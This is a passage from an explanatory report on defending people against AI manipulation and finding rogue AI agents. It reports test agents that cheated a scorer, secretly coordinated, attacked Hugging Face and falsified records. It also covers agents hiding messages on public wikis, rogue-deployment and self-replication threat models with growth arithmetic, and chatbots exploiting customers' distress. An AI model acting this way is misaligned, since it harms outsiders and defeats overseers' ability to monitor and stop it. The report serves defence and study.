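The 2024 experiment is encouraging because its effect remained after two months, whereas GPT-4o's political persuasion had lost more than half of its effect after one. Nobody has shown that the effect of correcting an AI's lies lasts as long. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured belief right after the correction, and the truthful AI always spoke last, but outside an experiment a lying AI can talk to people again after they have been corrected.

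Correcting one false belief may not protect people against the next. Two months after the Trump experiment, participants who had the debunking conversation were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. But a month after the Kirk experiment, participants who had its debunking conversation were about as likely as the control groups to believe conspiracy theories about a newer attack, on a church in Michigan.

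Regular help from an AI may even weaken people's own judgement. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons) describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged news headlines with images. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help, but once the chatbot was gone, they did worse on their own than they had before. The study was small, but if the result holds more widely, people who rely on a truthful AI will need its help whenever they meet a falsehood.

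## Detecting manipulation and filtering it for the user

People rarely ask a truthful AI about a message they have no reason to doubt. A filter reads messages as they arrive, whether or not the user suspects them, and can warn the user, add information or hide a message. It could run on the user's device, perhaps as a browser extension, or on the platform that carries the messages.

### Flagging manipulative passages

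The simplest filter is a classifier, a model that scores how likely each message is to be manipulative. The designer chooses a threshold, and the filter flags every message that scores above it.

*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) tested whether general-purpose language models could detect manipulation. The models judged AI-written hints to quiz questions, about half of them misleading. The two best models, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, caught 100% and 93% of the misleading hints, but about a third of the hints they flagged were not misleading. Most of these had been written to mislead but failed to. The models did this well only when they were given the prompt used to generate each hint, which a user's filter would rarely have.

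*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test, of companies' customer-service chatbots. In one example, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without instructions to promote the voucher, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Of the 15 models tested, 14 pushed the company's choice when instructed to, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it.

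The detectors had to distinguish this kind of exploitation from ordinary sales talk. Small models trained for the task were right 79% of the time when they read only the reply, and 83% when they also read the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training reached at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained detectors also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of customers who had said they were calm or had plenty of money. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words.

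People find the distinction hard too. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies, and their labels matched only moderately. An AI classifier's labels hardly matched either researcher's, and the team stopped using it.

### Training on manipulation made for study

A detector trained on old examples of manipulation may miss new techniques. One proposal is to have AI systems produce manipulation in studies, so that researchers can find new techniques before anyone uses them on the public.

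First, an AI tries to persuade volunteers of both true and false claims. A second AI compares the transcripts, looks for techniques that are more common in the arguments for false claims, and describes each one clearly enough for a person to check whether a passage uses it. Developers then train a detector on many examples of each technique. Finally, the first AI tries again with volunteers who have the detector's help, so it has to find new techniques, and the cycle repeats. The list of techniques could help fraudsters as much as defenders.

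Another objection is that a detector trained on lies about vaccines may not recognise lies about investments. In a similar test by Jiang and colleagues, detectors had more trouble with unfamiliar techniques than with unfamiliar subjects. The researchers trained the detectors on manipulation that AI systems had produced for the study, then measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a random exploitative reply than to a random innocent one. Leaving one of 12 subjects, such as health or travel, out of the training lowered this figure only from 88.6% to 88.4%. Leaving out one kind of vulnerability lowered it from 84% to 73%. The chatbots' techniques varied with the customer's vulnerability. They mostly offered anxious customers relief, while they told customers short of money that the cost was really a saving.

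But every conversation in that study was a single reply about a choice between two options, so the topics may have varied less than those of real conversations. Results from the related task of recognising AI-written text also give reason for caution. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), one detector fell to between 50% and 61% on the same measure when tested on a new collection of questions, while another stayed above 91%. Stylistic signs can also depend on the model. Wilczyński and colleagues found that misleading hints were longer than truthful ones for four of the five models they studied, but shorter for GPT-4.

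### When most messages are innocent

Most of these tests used about as many manipulative messages as innocent ones. Manipulation is probably much rarer in ordinary life, so a larger share of a detector's warnings would be false.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones (its false positive rate). It flags 90 of the 100 manipulative messages and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only 90 of its 585 warnings, about 15%, are right. For half its warnings to be right while it still catches 90% of the manipulative messages, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

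A stricter threshold for flagging messages would reduce false alarms but miss more manipulation. A second check on the flagged messages would also reduce false alarms, if it makes different mistakes from the first.

| Design | Manipulative messages flagged | Innocent messages flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Stricter threshold that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.5% | 60 | about 50 | 55% |
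| Second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Second check that also catches 90% but repeats half the false alarms | 81 | about 248 | 25% |

Two similar language models may well repeat each other's false alarms. A better second check would use a different method, such as searching for the facts or asking a person.

The 5% rate may also be optimistic. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) is a prototype that monitors a conversation with a chatbot. When users could see its warnings and easily dismiss them, it caught about 87% of the chatbot's planned manipulative replies and wrongly flagged about 23% of the others. Over a third of the replies were manipulative, so roughly two-thirds of the warnings were correct. If 1% of the replies had been manipulative, only about 4% of the warnings would have been correct.

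A detector can be more accurate if it judges whole conversations rather than single messages. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, it will flag at least one message in 64% of honest conversations that contain 20 messages from a chatbot. If it waited for five flags before warning the user, it would wrongly warn in only about 0.3% of them. Suppose 1% of chatbots are manipulative and manipulate in half of their messages. The detector would catch nearly all of them, and about 80% of its warnings would be right. These figures assume that the detector's mistakes are independent, but an honest chatbot with an unusually warm style might set it off repeatedly.

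### A second answer beside the first

A filter can put the user's question to a separate, truthful model and show both answers instead of judging the original message. The second answer may include important evidence that the first leaves out.

In *TruthBot*, Chandler built a prototype of this and tested it in 18,000 simulated conversations about 15 claims, with AI models playing the users. Without the second answer, a manipulative model moved the simulated users' beliefs 19 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, away from the side the evidence favoured. The second answer reduced this effect by 30% to 71% in five of six set-ups and reversed it in the sixth. In a set-up that Chandler broke down by claim, the second answer worked very well on vaccines and hardly at all on economic sanctions or the health effects of 5G masts.

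A third model compared the two answers and caught at least 94% of the manipulation. Half the conversations were manipulative, and 56% to 92% of the model's warnings were right. Even the best of these results implies a false positive rate of about 8%, so if 1% of conversations were manipulative, only about 11% of its warnings would be right.

Chandler calls the second model "guaranteed-truthful", but it was only instructed to be complete and balanced. Real people may also gain less from the comparison than simulated ones. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This helped them when the AI's preferred answer was right, but did not help significantly when that answer was wrong. Two conflicting answers show the user that something is in dispute, but the user still has to work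 out which one to believe.

### Adding context and exposing motives

A filter can also leave the message unchanged and attach a note. Tarsney proposes AI systems that add missing context to machine-written statements. In his news channel example, a note could give the group's share of the population and its share of crimes. Developers could train the system by rewarding notes that bring readers closer to the conclusions people reach after studying a question at length. He also proposes that publishers of machine-written text disclose the model, the prompt and the unedited output, so that the filter could check whether somebody had asked for a misleading text.

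*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested simpler notes about the chatbot itself. In its experiments, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points when they saw no notice, 13.1 when a label told them the content was AI-generated, and only 6.3 when they also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know this, but this evidence suggests that telling them what the chatbot is trying to do would help more.

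A filter usually has no access to the instructions a company gives its chatbot. When a company had told its chatbot to hide its goal, Jiang and colleagues' detectors could barely detect whether the company was behind a sales push. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals helped considerably, but Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms could require companies to register their commercial goals.

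An even simpler notice may work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people before a conversation that someone can prompt an AI to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in political opinions by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

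A detector therefore has to protect users better than a fixed warning at the top of a chat window. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that a very good one might. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, such as support for risky financial decisions. Without a filter, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points in the chatbot's direction. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points when a filter marked manipulative replies and explained the tactic and the hidden aim. But because the classifier had failed, the researchers had the chatbot record its chosen tactic before each reply, and the filter displayed that record. The experiment therefore shows what nearly perfect detection might achieve. It did not compare the filter with a general warning.

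Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a real classifier, which sometimes raised false alarms. They divided 150 people into five groups, who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them at set points. In one group, an animated dog barked when the classifier detected manipulation, and users could dismiss the warning. People in this group followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without a filter. 13% chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 50% without a filter. Making people write a reply to each warning had no clear benefit. The results are preliminary because each group had only 30 people.

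Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less. But the banner barely changed how sure they were that they were in the right, and it didn't make them more willing to make amends. Allan Brooks's problem was also flattery, so a warning that halves political persuasion might have done little for him.

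### Looking for coordination

These filters examine one message or conversation at a time, so they do little against a thousand fake accounts whose posts each look reasonable. According to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), people recognise AI-written text 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the influence of coordinated accounts is visible only in the overall shift of opinion.

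Platforms can look for accounts that act together while posing as independent, which researchers call coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A typical detector connects two accounts when they do the same unusual thing, such as sharing the same link within a minute, and then looks for groups with many connections between them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes newer systems that also compare how accounts write, so they can find groups that post at the same times in similar language.

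Fake groups are rare, so false matches are a problem here too. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If each unrelated pair had a one-in-a-billion chance of some coincidence, about 500 pairs would still show it, so a detector needs to find repeated coincidences across a whole group. Even then, somebody has to check whether the group is fake, because real groups such as football fans and political activists also share the same links at the same time.

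A network of AI accounts can avoid the more obvious signs of coordination, and *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a simulated network on which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy. But *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns even without direct human control. If they do so outside experiments, they will leave some of the traces that platforms already look for. Users can't run this kind of detector themselves because it needs data on a large number of accounts.

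### What a filter costs its user

A good filter may make people less careful. In a quiz that Wilczyński and colleagues ran, players followed a misleading AI hint about a third of the time, and those who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were worse at spotting misleading ones. Users may likewise take the absence of a warning as approval, so if a filter catches 90% of manipulative messages, the other 10% may look safe. Smith and colleagues also worry that a filter could reassure people enough that they continue a conversation they would be better off leaving.

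Filters could also isolate people from disagreement. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced persuasion on political issues where both sides have reasonable arguments, so they may have made people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. If a filter attached such warnings only to views its user dislikes, the user would find those views easier to dismiss. There is some evidence that warnings don't always make accurate arguments less persuasive. In *Just the facts*, telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its success in debunking conspiracy theories, though the estimate was imprecise. Designers can limit the risk of isolation by adding notes instead of hiding messages, and by applying the same test to messages the user agrees with.

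Filtering also raises a privacy problem, because the filter has to read whatever it checks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive. They chose an open-weight model so that a later version could run on the user's device, but their prototype sent conversations to a server they ran. The best of the nine open-weight models they compared matched the planned manipulation on 92% of turns, while the worst matched it on 40% because it flagged almost everything. A private filter is therefore useful only if a model that fits on the user's device is accurate enough.

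Whoever runs a widely used filter can influence which arguments people take seriously, and so could an attacker who took it over. Tarsney considers filters run by regulators, by reputable organisations under an industry standard, or by charities that offer browser extensions. He finds notes on all AI-generated content much less objectionable than notes that a government or large company attaches only to content it dislikes. An optional extension gives its maker the least power, because users can replace it, but it protects only people who install it. Leaving the final decision to volunteers, as X does with AI-written notes, also limits the operator's power.

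### Proving origin instead of judging content

Two other defences do not require deciding what is manipulative. With proof of origin, a camera or publisher attaches a digital signature to a photograph or recording. Software can then check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. With proof of humanity, a platform requires evidence, such as an official identity document, that each account belongs to a different person. An operator who wants a thousand accounts then needs the cooperation, or the stolen documents, of a thousand people.

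A valid signature is very hard to forge, but a missing one means little as long as most honest photographs are unsigned. A signed photograph can also mislead through what it leaves out. A verified person can rent their account to somebody else or let an AI write their posts. Identity checks may exclude people without documents and endanger those who need to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

Proving the origin of text is harder. Tarsney notes that developers have struggled to embed hidden marks that are hard to remove, and that a few sentences may be too short to carry much information. He thinks a more promising approach is for AI companies to keep records of what their models write, so that others can check a suspicious text against them. This works only while a few companies control the capable models, because someone running an open-weight model can choose not to keep records.

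Proof of where content came from, or that a human is behind an account, is most useful against forged recordings and crowds of fake accounts. It would do little about a chatbot that people already know is an AI, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a label didn't change the chatbot's persuasive effect. They note that such labels might still help in a social media feed, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote a post.

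## What a rogue agent is and how one could multiply

A filter that checks messages can't help with an AI agent that is running on somebody's server without permission. A defending AI has to find such an agent before anyone can remove it, and what it should look for depends on how the agent got there. People use the phrase "rogue AI" for at least four situations:

- An agent oversteps its permission while doing a task that its developer gave it.
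- Agents run inside an AI company without the company's knowledge.
- An agent runs on stolen or openly released weights, and nobody is in charge of it.
- A criminal directs an agent that attacks other people's computers.

The main practical difference is who can switch the agent off. A developer can stop an overstepping agent as soon as it notices the problem, because it controls the machines the agent runs on. A company can also stop unauthorised agents on its own machines, but it has to discover them first. When nobody is in charge of the agent, defenders have to find every machine it runs on to stop it.

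An agent that obeys a criminal isn't strictly rogue, because it does what the person responsible for it wants. Such an agent still matters here because its victims may be unable to tell it apart from one that nobody controls.

Overstepping and criminal use have both happened. The evidence so far for unauthorised agents inside companies, and for agents with nobody in charge, comes from tests and forecasts.

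### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of overstepping is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

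These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026).

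The trouble began because some test tasks required agents to exploit a flaw that nobody could exploit. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within four hours they had a method of producing the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer and disqualify them for cheating. They spent the next days trying to find out how the scorer worked, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues.

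*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published by The Decoder before METR finished its work, repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions. METR found that this was a weaker motive, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. It also learned that OpenAI's scorer never made the check the agents were worried about. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, so they didn't need the attack even to cheat.

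The agents were surprisingly well organised. One of them took over the work of the agent that had started the message board, and in its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the shared effort and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

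OpenAI launched all the agents, including the one that took over its predecessor's work, so none of this was rogue replication. The number of agents rose on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, describes them as completely separate agents that did not grow from a single one.

The agents also did nothing effective to outlast the test. Early on 12 July a large share of their runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not establish. By that morning all the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified were gone, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. A replicating agent would have started copies of itself elsewhere beforehand. Replication requires computing power, and the agents did gain the use of a cloud computer that somebody else was renting, but METR describes them using it for shared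 tools, not for running more agents.

METR's account has gaps. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR noticed were small tests. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems also continued after 13 July, the last day METR examined.

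The agents on the German wiki and Mythos 5 in AISI's security exercise overstepped while doing tasks that people had given them, and those people could end the runs. An agent's developer may still take weeks to notice the problem, and the agent can harm outsiders. But the number of such agents depends on how many the developer launches.

### Unauthorised agents inside an AI company

An AI company would be a convenient place for agents to run in secret because it already has the weights of the strongest models and a very large number of chips. The agents would not have to steal the weights or pay for computing power. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the term "rogue deployment" for this kind of danger. The AI itself, a dishonest employee, an outside hacker, or several of these together could start one.

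METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The report assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI. METR then assessed whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards.

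Some of the evidence came from a separate exercise at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an internal tester spent three weeks imagining he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, so a company that seriously tried to find and stop one would probably have succeeded. METR did not report that any agent had started a rogue deployment, only that it could not confidently rule out the possibility.

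An AI might multiply for a more ordinary reason than wanting to survive or gain power. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in broke rules on a large scale to pass a test. An agent might secretly start extra helpers for the same reason, if it expected them to improve its score.

METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Models have become considerably more capable since March, so the finding that agents could not make a deployment robust may no longer hold. The companies may also have improved their monitoring, especially after July.

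The assessment depended on the companies' goodwill. None could veto the published report, but each could remove its own non-public information or withdraw without an announcement. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. A commenter on the summary thought the basic problem was that METR needs the companies more than they need METR.

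### Agents with nobody in charge

An agent that left its developer's computers, or that somebody launched and then abandoned, would have to support itself. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR published in November 2024, describes how such agents could multiply. The weights of a capable model first have to spread, through release or theft. Agents running on those weights then earn money, acquire computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. They resist being shut down, and eventually there are enough of them to do serious harm.

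The weights of some models have already spread because their developers released them. The most capable models are usually not open, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the gap between the best closed and open models at only four to eight months, depending on the measure. If that gap holds, an open model will be able to replicate itself within a year of the first closed model that can, even if nobody steals any weights.

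PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary, reports the threat model's finding that rogue agents could earn a significant income illegally, for example from existing kinds of scams. It also reports the finding that they could obtain large numbers of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, outside legitimate channels.

A rogue agent can commit fraud from anywhere, but it needs powerful hardware to run. Cutting off its computing power is difficult because many ordinary businesses rent the same hardware, so a cloud company would have to examine everyone who rents a machine with eight high-end GPUs. The largest models may not fit on one such machine, which would make them more expensive to run and harder to hide. Smaller models are cheaper but less likely to earn enough to cover their costs.

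### How fast the copies could multiply

Whether the number of copies grows depends on how much each one earns, how much it costs to run, and how quickly defenders remove it. Suppose each copy earns *e* dollars a month and costs *c* dollars a month to run. Each month, defenders remove a share *d* of the copies, along with the money those copies earned. The surviving copies spend all their money on running copies the next month.

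If there are N copies this month, there will be N × (1 − d) × e/c next month. The population grows when (1 − d)e/c is greater than 1. To make it shrink, defenders have to remove more than a fraction 1 − c/e of the copies every month.

If each copy earns $1,500 a month and costs $1,000 a month, defenders have to remove more than a third of the copies each month to make their number shrink. If there are 100 copies at the start, small differences in the removal rate lead to very different numbers after a year.

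| Share removed each month | Monthly change in the number of copies | Copies after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | +50% | about 13,000 |
| 20% | +20% | about 890 |
| One third | none | 100 |
| 40% | −10% | 28 |
| 50% | −25% | 3 |

These earnings and costs are only an illustration, and $1,000 a month may be too low. *Artificial Influence* gives an upper figure of $20 an hour for hardware, or about $14,600 for a month of continuous use. One machine can run several agents on the same model at once, but about 15 would have to share it to bring the cost down to $1,000 each.

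Defenders can also reduce what each copy earns relative to its costs. If banks blocked a third of the fraudulent payments, each copy would earn $1,000 instead of $1,500, and removing any copies at all would make the population shrink. If earnings stayed at $1,500 but the cost of running a copy fell to $500, defenders would have to remove more than two-thirds of the copies each month to shrink the population.

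The calculation assumes that the ten-thousandth copy earns as much as the first, but copies running the same scams would compete for the same victims. Suppose the scams could bring in at most $15 million a month. With no removals, growth would stop at 15,000 copies, when each one earned just enough to cover its $1,000 cost. If defenders removed 20% of the copies each month, growth would stop at 12,000. Removing 20% a month matters much more early on, when it cuts the number of copies after a year from 13,000 to 890. Once the scams are bringing in all they can, defenders would achieve more by halving the available income, which would halve the maximum number of copies.

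The removal rate would probably not stay constant either. Copies of one agent may all leave the same recognisable trace, so finding one helps defenders find the rest. But the surviving copies will tend to be those that hide best, which would make each round of removals harder than the last.

### Why a shutdown might fail

According to PulseAugur's account of the threat model, authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of computers running rogue agents. The clusters can be in many countries, and a computer that runs a language model for a rogue agent may look much like one that runs it for a business.

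The growth calculation suggests another reason, which is that a shutdown has to be almost complete. Suppose there are 200 hidden clusters, and authorities have an independent 95% chance of finding each one. On average they will miss ten, and the chance that they miss none is about 1 in 28,500. If the number of clusters then grows from ten by 50% a month, it will be back to 200 in about seven and a half months. An incomplete shutdown can still be worthwhile, but defenders have to keep repeating it.

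The agents would do some harm long before their population was large, because they would support themselves through crime. In the example with 12,000 copies, victims would lose $15 million a month. The greater fear is that a large population of agents with money, computing power and no one able to stop them could do something much worse than fraud.

METR nevertheless gave lower priority to testing whether models had reached a specific threshold for rogue replication. It decided to concentrate on broader abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances and working autonomously.

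There is a good argument for that choice. Most adults could open an account and rent a server, so being able to do the same does not show that an agent is very dangerous. An agent that can hack as well as the best human experts is dangerous even if it never copies itself, and it could do a lot of damage from inside the company that built it. On this view, a replication test is useful mainly as an early warning, because a model that fails it is unlikely to be capable of anything worse.

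The main reason to worry about replication separately is that rogue agents would not need employees. Police often catch criminal groups by following their members, arresting them or persuading them to talk. A population of agents with only moderate skills might last for years because it would have no human members.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench is a set of 20 tests that measure the abilities an agent would need to replicate. In one test, the agent has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another, it has to buy computing power from a cloud company. AISI reported that on 11 of the tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

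The models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves to a new machine and keeping their access to it. Replication requires an agent to get through every stage unnoticed, so a moderate improvement at each stage could make it much more likely. If there were four stages and an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each, it would complete all four 13% of the time. At 90%, it would complete them 66% of the time.

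AISI warns that the tests are simplified, so a model that passes them might fail on the real internet. But the results are more than a year old. AISI estimated in the same report that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling at least every eight months, so today's models would probably do considerably better. AISI had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are not an example of this either.

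Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already reached a more alarming conclusion in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and reported that both could copy themselves, do so to avoid being shut down, and produce a chain of copies in which each made the next. Neither model was among the strongest of its time.

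Other evaluators had tested stronger models and found that they could not replicate themselves. The follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), attributes the disagreement to a difference in method. Earlier evaluators had tested the necessary skills one at a time and often concluded that models lacked the planning and persistence to use them, whereas the Fudan researchers gave their agents the whole task.

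The two sides also seem to mean different things by replication. If an agent already has access to an open-weight model's files, replicating may take little more than copying them and starting a program. That is much easier than earning money, passing an identity check, renting a machine and staying on it unnoticed. So an agent might be able to copy itself long before it could support the copies. For the growth calculation, the Fudan experiments are evidence that one copy can become two, but not that a copy can earn more than it costs.

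Pan and colleagues go well beyond their results when they warn that such systems could form "an AI species" and conspire against people. Their more modest finding, that fairly weak open models can copy themselves, still matters for defence. If it is right, copying will soon stop being a barrier for rogue agents, and their main obstacles will be getting money and computing power and avoiding detection.

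### Malware that runs on other people's models

Criminals already use other people's AI models and leave the owners to pay for the computing power, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack tool that searches the internet for AI models left open to strangers, then uses them to plan its break-ins. This also lets the attackers avoid the account bans that an AI company would impose for abuse.

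Symantec discovered the tool with a honeypot, a decoy that attracts and records intruders. This one posed as an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the attackers took it for a real model and sent it their complete instructions, which were to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that uses the victim's computer to produce cryptocurrency. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

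The honeypot recorded these instructions but did not carry them out, as Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The capture is therefore good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but not of how well the tool works. Symantec found nothing new in the individual techniques, but was concerned that a single agent combined them, because this lets less skilled criminals run a broad attack.

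Other companies have seen similar attempts. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who hijacked the company's decoy model servers between March and May 2026. Two of them used the servers to run autonomous hacking tools. The security company Sysdig observed another attacker doing this in June. All three companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in drawing attention to them, but they recorded the attempts independently.

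These tools are a long way from rogue replication. A person chooses the goal and presumably collects the money, and the tool that Symantec captured was designed to spread cryptocurrency software, not copies of an AI model. But an agent with nobody in charge could use the same method. In the growth calculation, if hijacking cut the monthly cost of a copy from $1,000 to $100 and each copy still earned $1,500, defenders would have to remove more than 93% of the copies each month.

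The number of models left open to strangers would then limit growth more than money would. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, in more than 130 countries. Many of these computers can probably run only small models, and an owner who notices the intrusion can block access, so hijacked models are likely to be less reliable than rented ones.

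An agent that borrows models would also be easier to move and hide, because it doesn't need to carry any weights, only its instructions, some ordinary software and a list of models it can reach. Together these take up far less space than the weights of a capable model. Searching for large stolen files or unexplained GPU use could miss such an agent. Symantec's decoy worked because the tool had to contact strangers' computers to find a model. An agent that rented and paid for its own hardware might never contact a decoy.

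## Searching for rogue agents on the open internet

An agent that never touches a decoy may still write something in public. After the Hugging Face break-in, a few researchers searched public websites for signs of other agents. In late August 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, they found the posts on DseWiki, the German wiki. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective research group published the discovery on 4 September with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The posts had been public since 24 May.

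This search and the searches it prompted are the main evidence on how well outsiders can find rogue agents. These searches concerned agents that overstepped while working on tasks for OpenAI, which could switch them off. They are weaker evidence about agents that nobody controls, which would have more reason to hide.

### Guessing where agents would leave messages

Nobody can read the whole web, so a search has to start with a guess about where agents would go. The four researchers tried several methods, and in the one that worked, they asked Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to list kinds of web software where an agent with restricted access might still be able to leave text. The list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They used a script to explore each category further. When they asked Kimi for well-known examples, the second wiki program it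 named was apparently the one DseWiki runs on, or a closely related one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes their account in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

The AI saved time here, but it only produced a shortlist, which an expert on old websites could also have written. The researchers still had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, remove personal details and work out what the agents had been trying to do. Four other people helped them analyse the files and a fifth helped with translation.

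We also can't learn much from one good guess about how often such guesses fail. The researchers couldn't measure how many meeting places their methods missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

Willison wondered how the agents had settled on such an obscure wiki, and suggested that training might have rewarded agents for using it, so that later agents already knew where to look. If so, the best way to find a model's meeting places may be to ask the same model where it would leave a message. Outsiders can only ask models they have access to, and these agents may have run on an internal model. Kimi's success suggests that a different company's model can sometimes make the same guess, perhaps because both models learned from much of the same text.

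### How many posts there were

News reports gave different figures for the size of the find because they counted different things. The researchers' total is about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) put the number on DseWiki alone at roughly 17,000. Willison's figure of about 13,000 covers only the week after 16 June, when activity suddenly jumped.

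A fourth account, OECD's AI-generated summary *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), does not fit the others as well. It reports more than 15,000 edits and dates the start of the incident to May 2023, three years too early. Anyone who uses AI to search for agents also has to check what the AI reports.

The real total is probably somewhat higher than 18,000. According to collusion.wiki, DseWiki reliably keeps old versions only of edits longer than 64 characters, and another wiki the agents used does so only for edits longer than 100, so a few deleted pages are permanently lost. Agents are harder to count than posts, because one agent can sign with several names and several agents can share a name.

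### From one site to many

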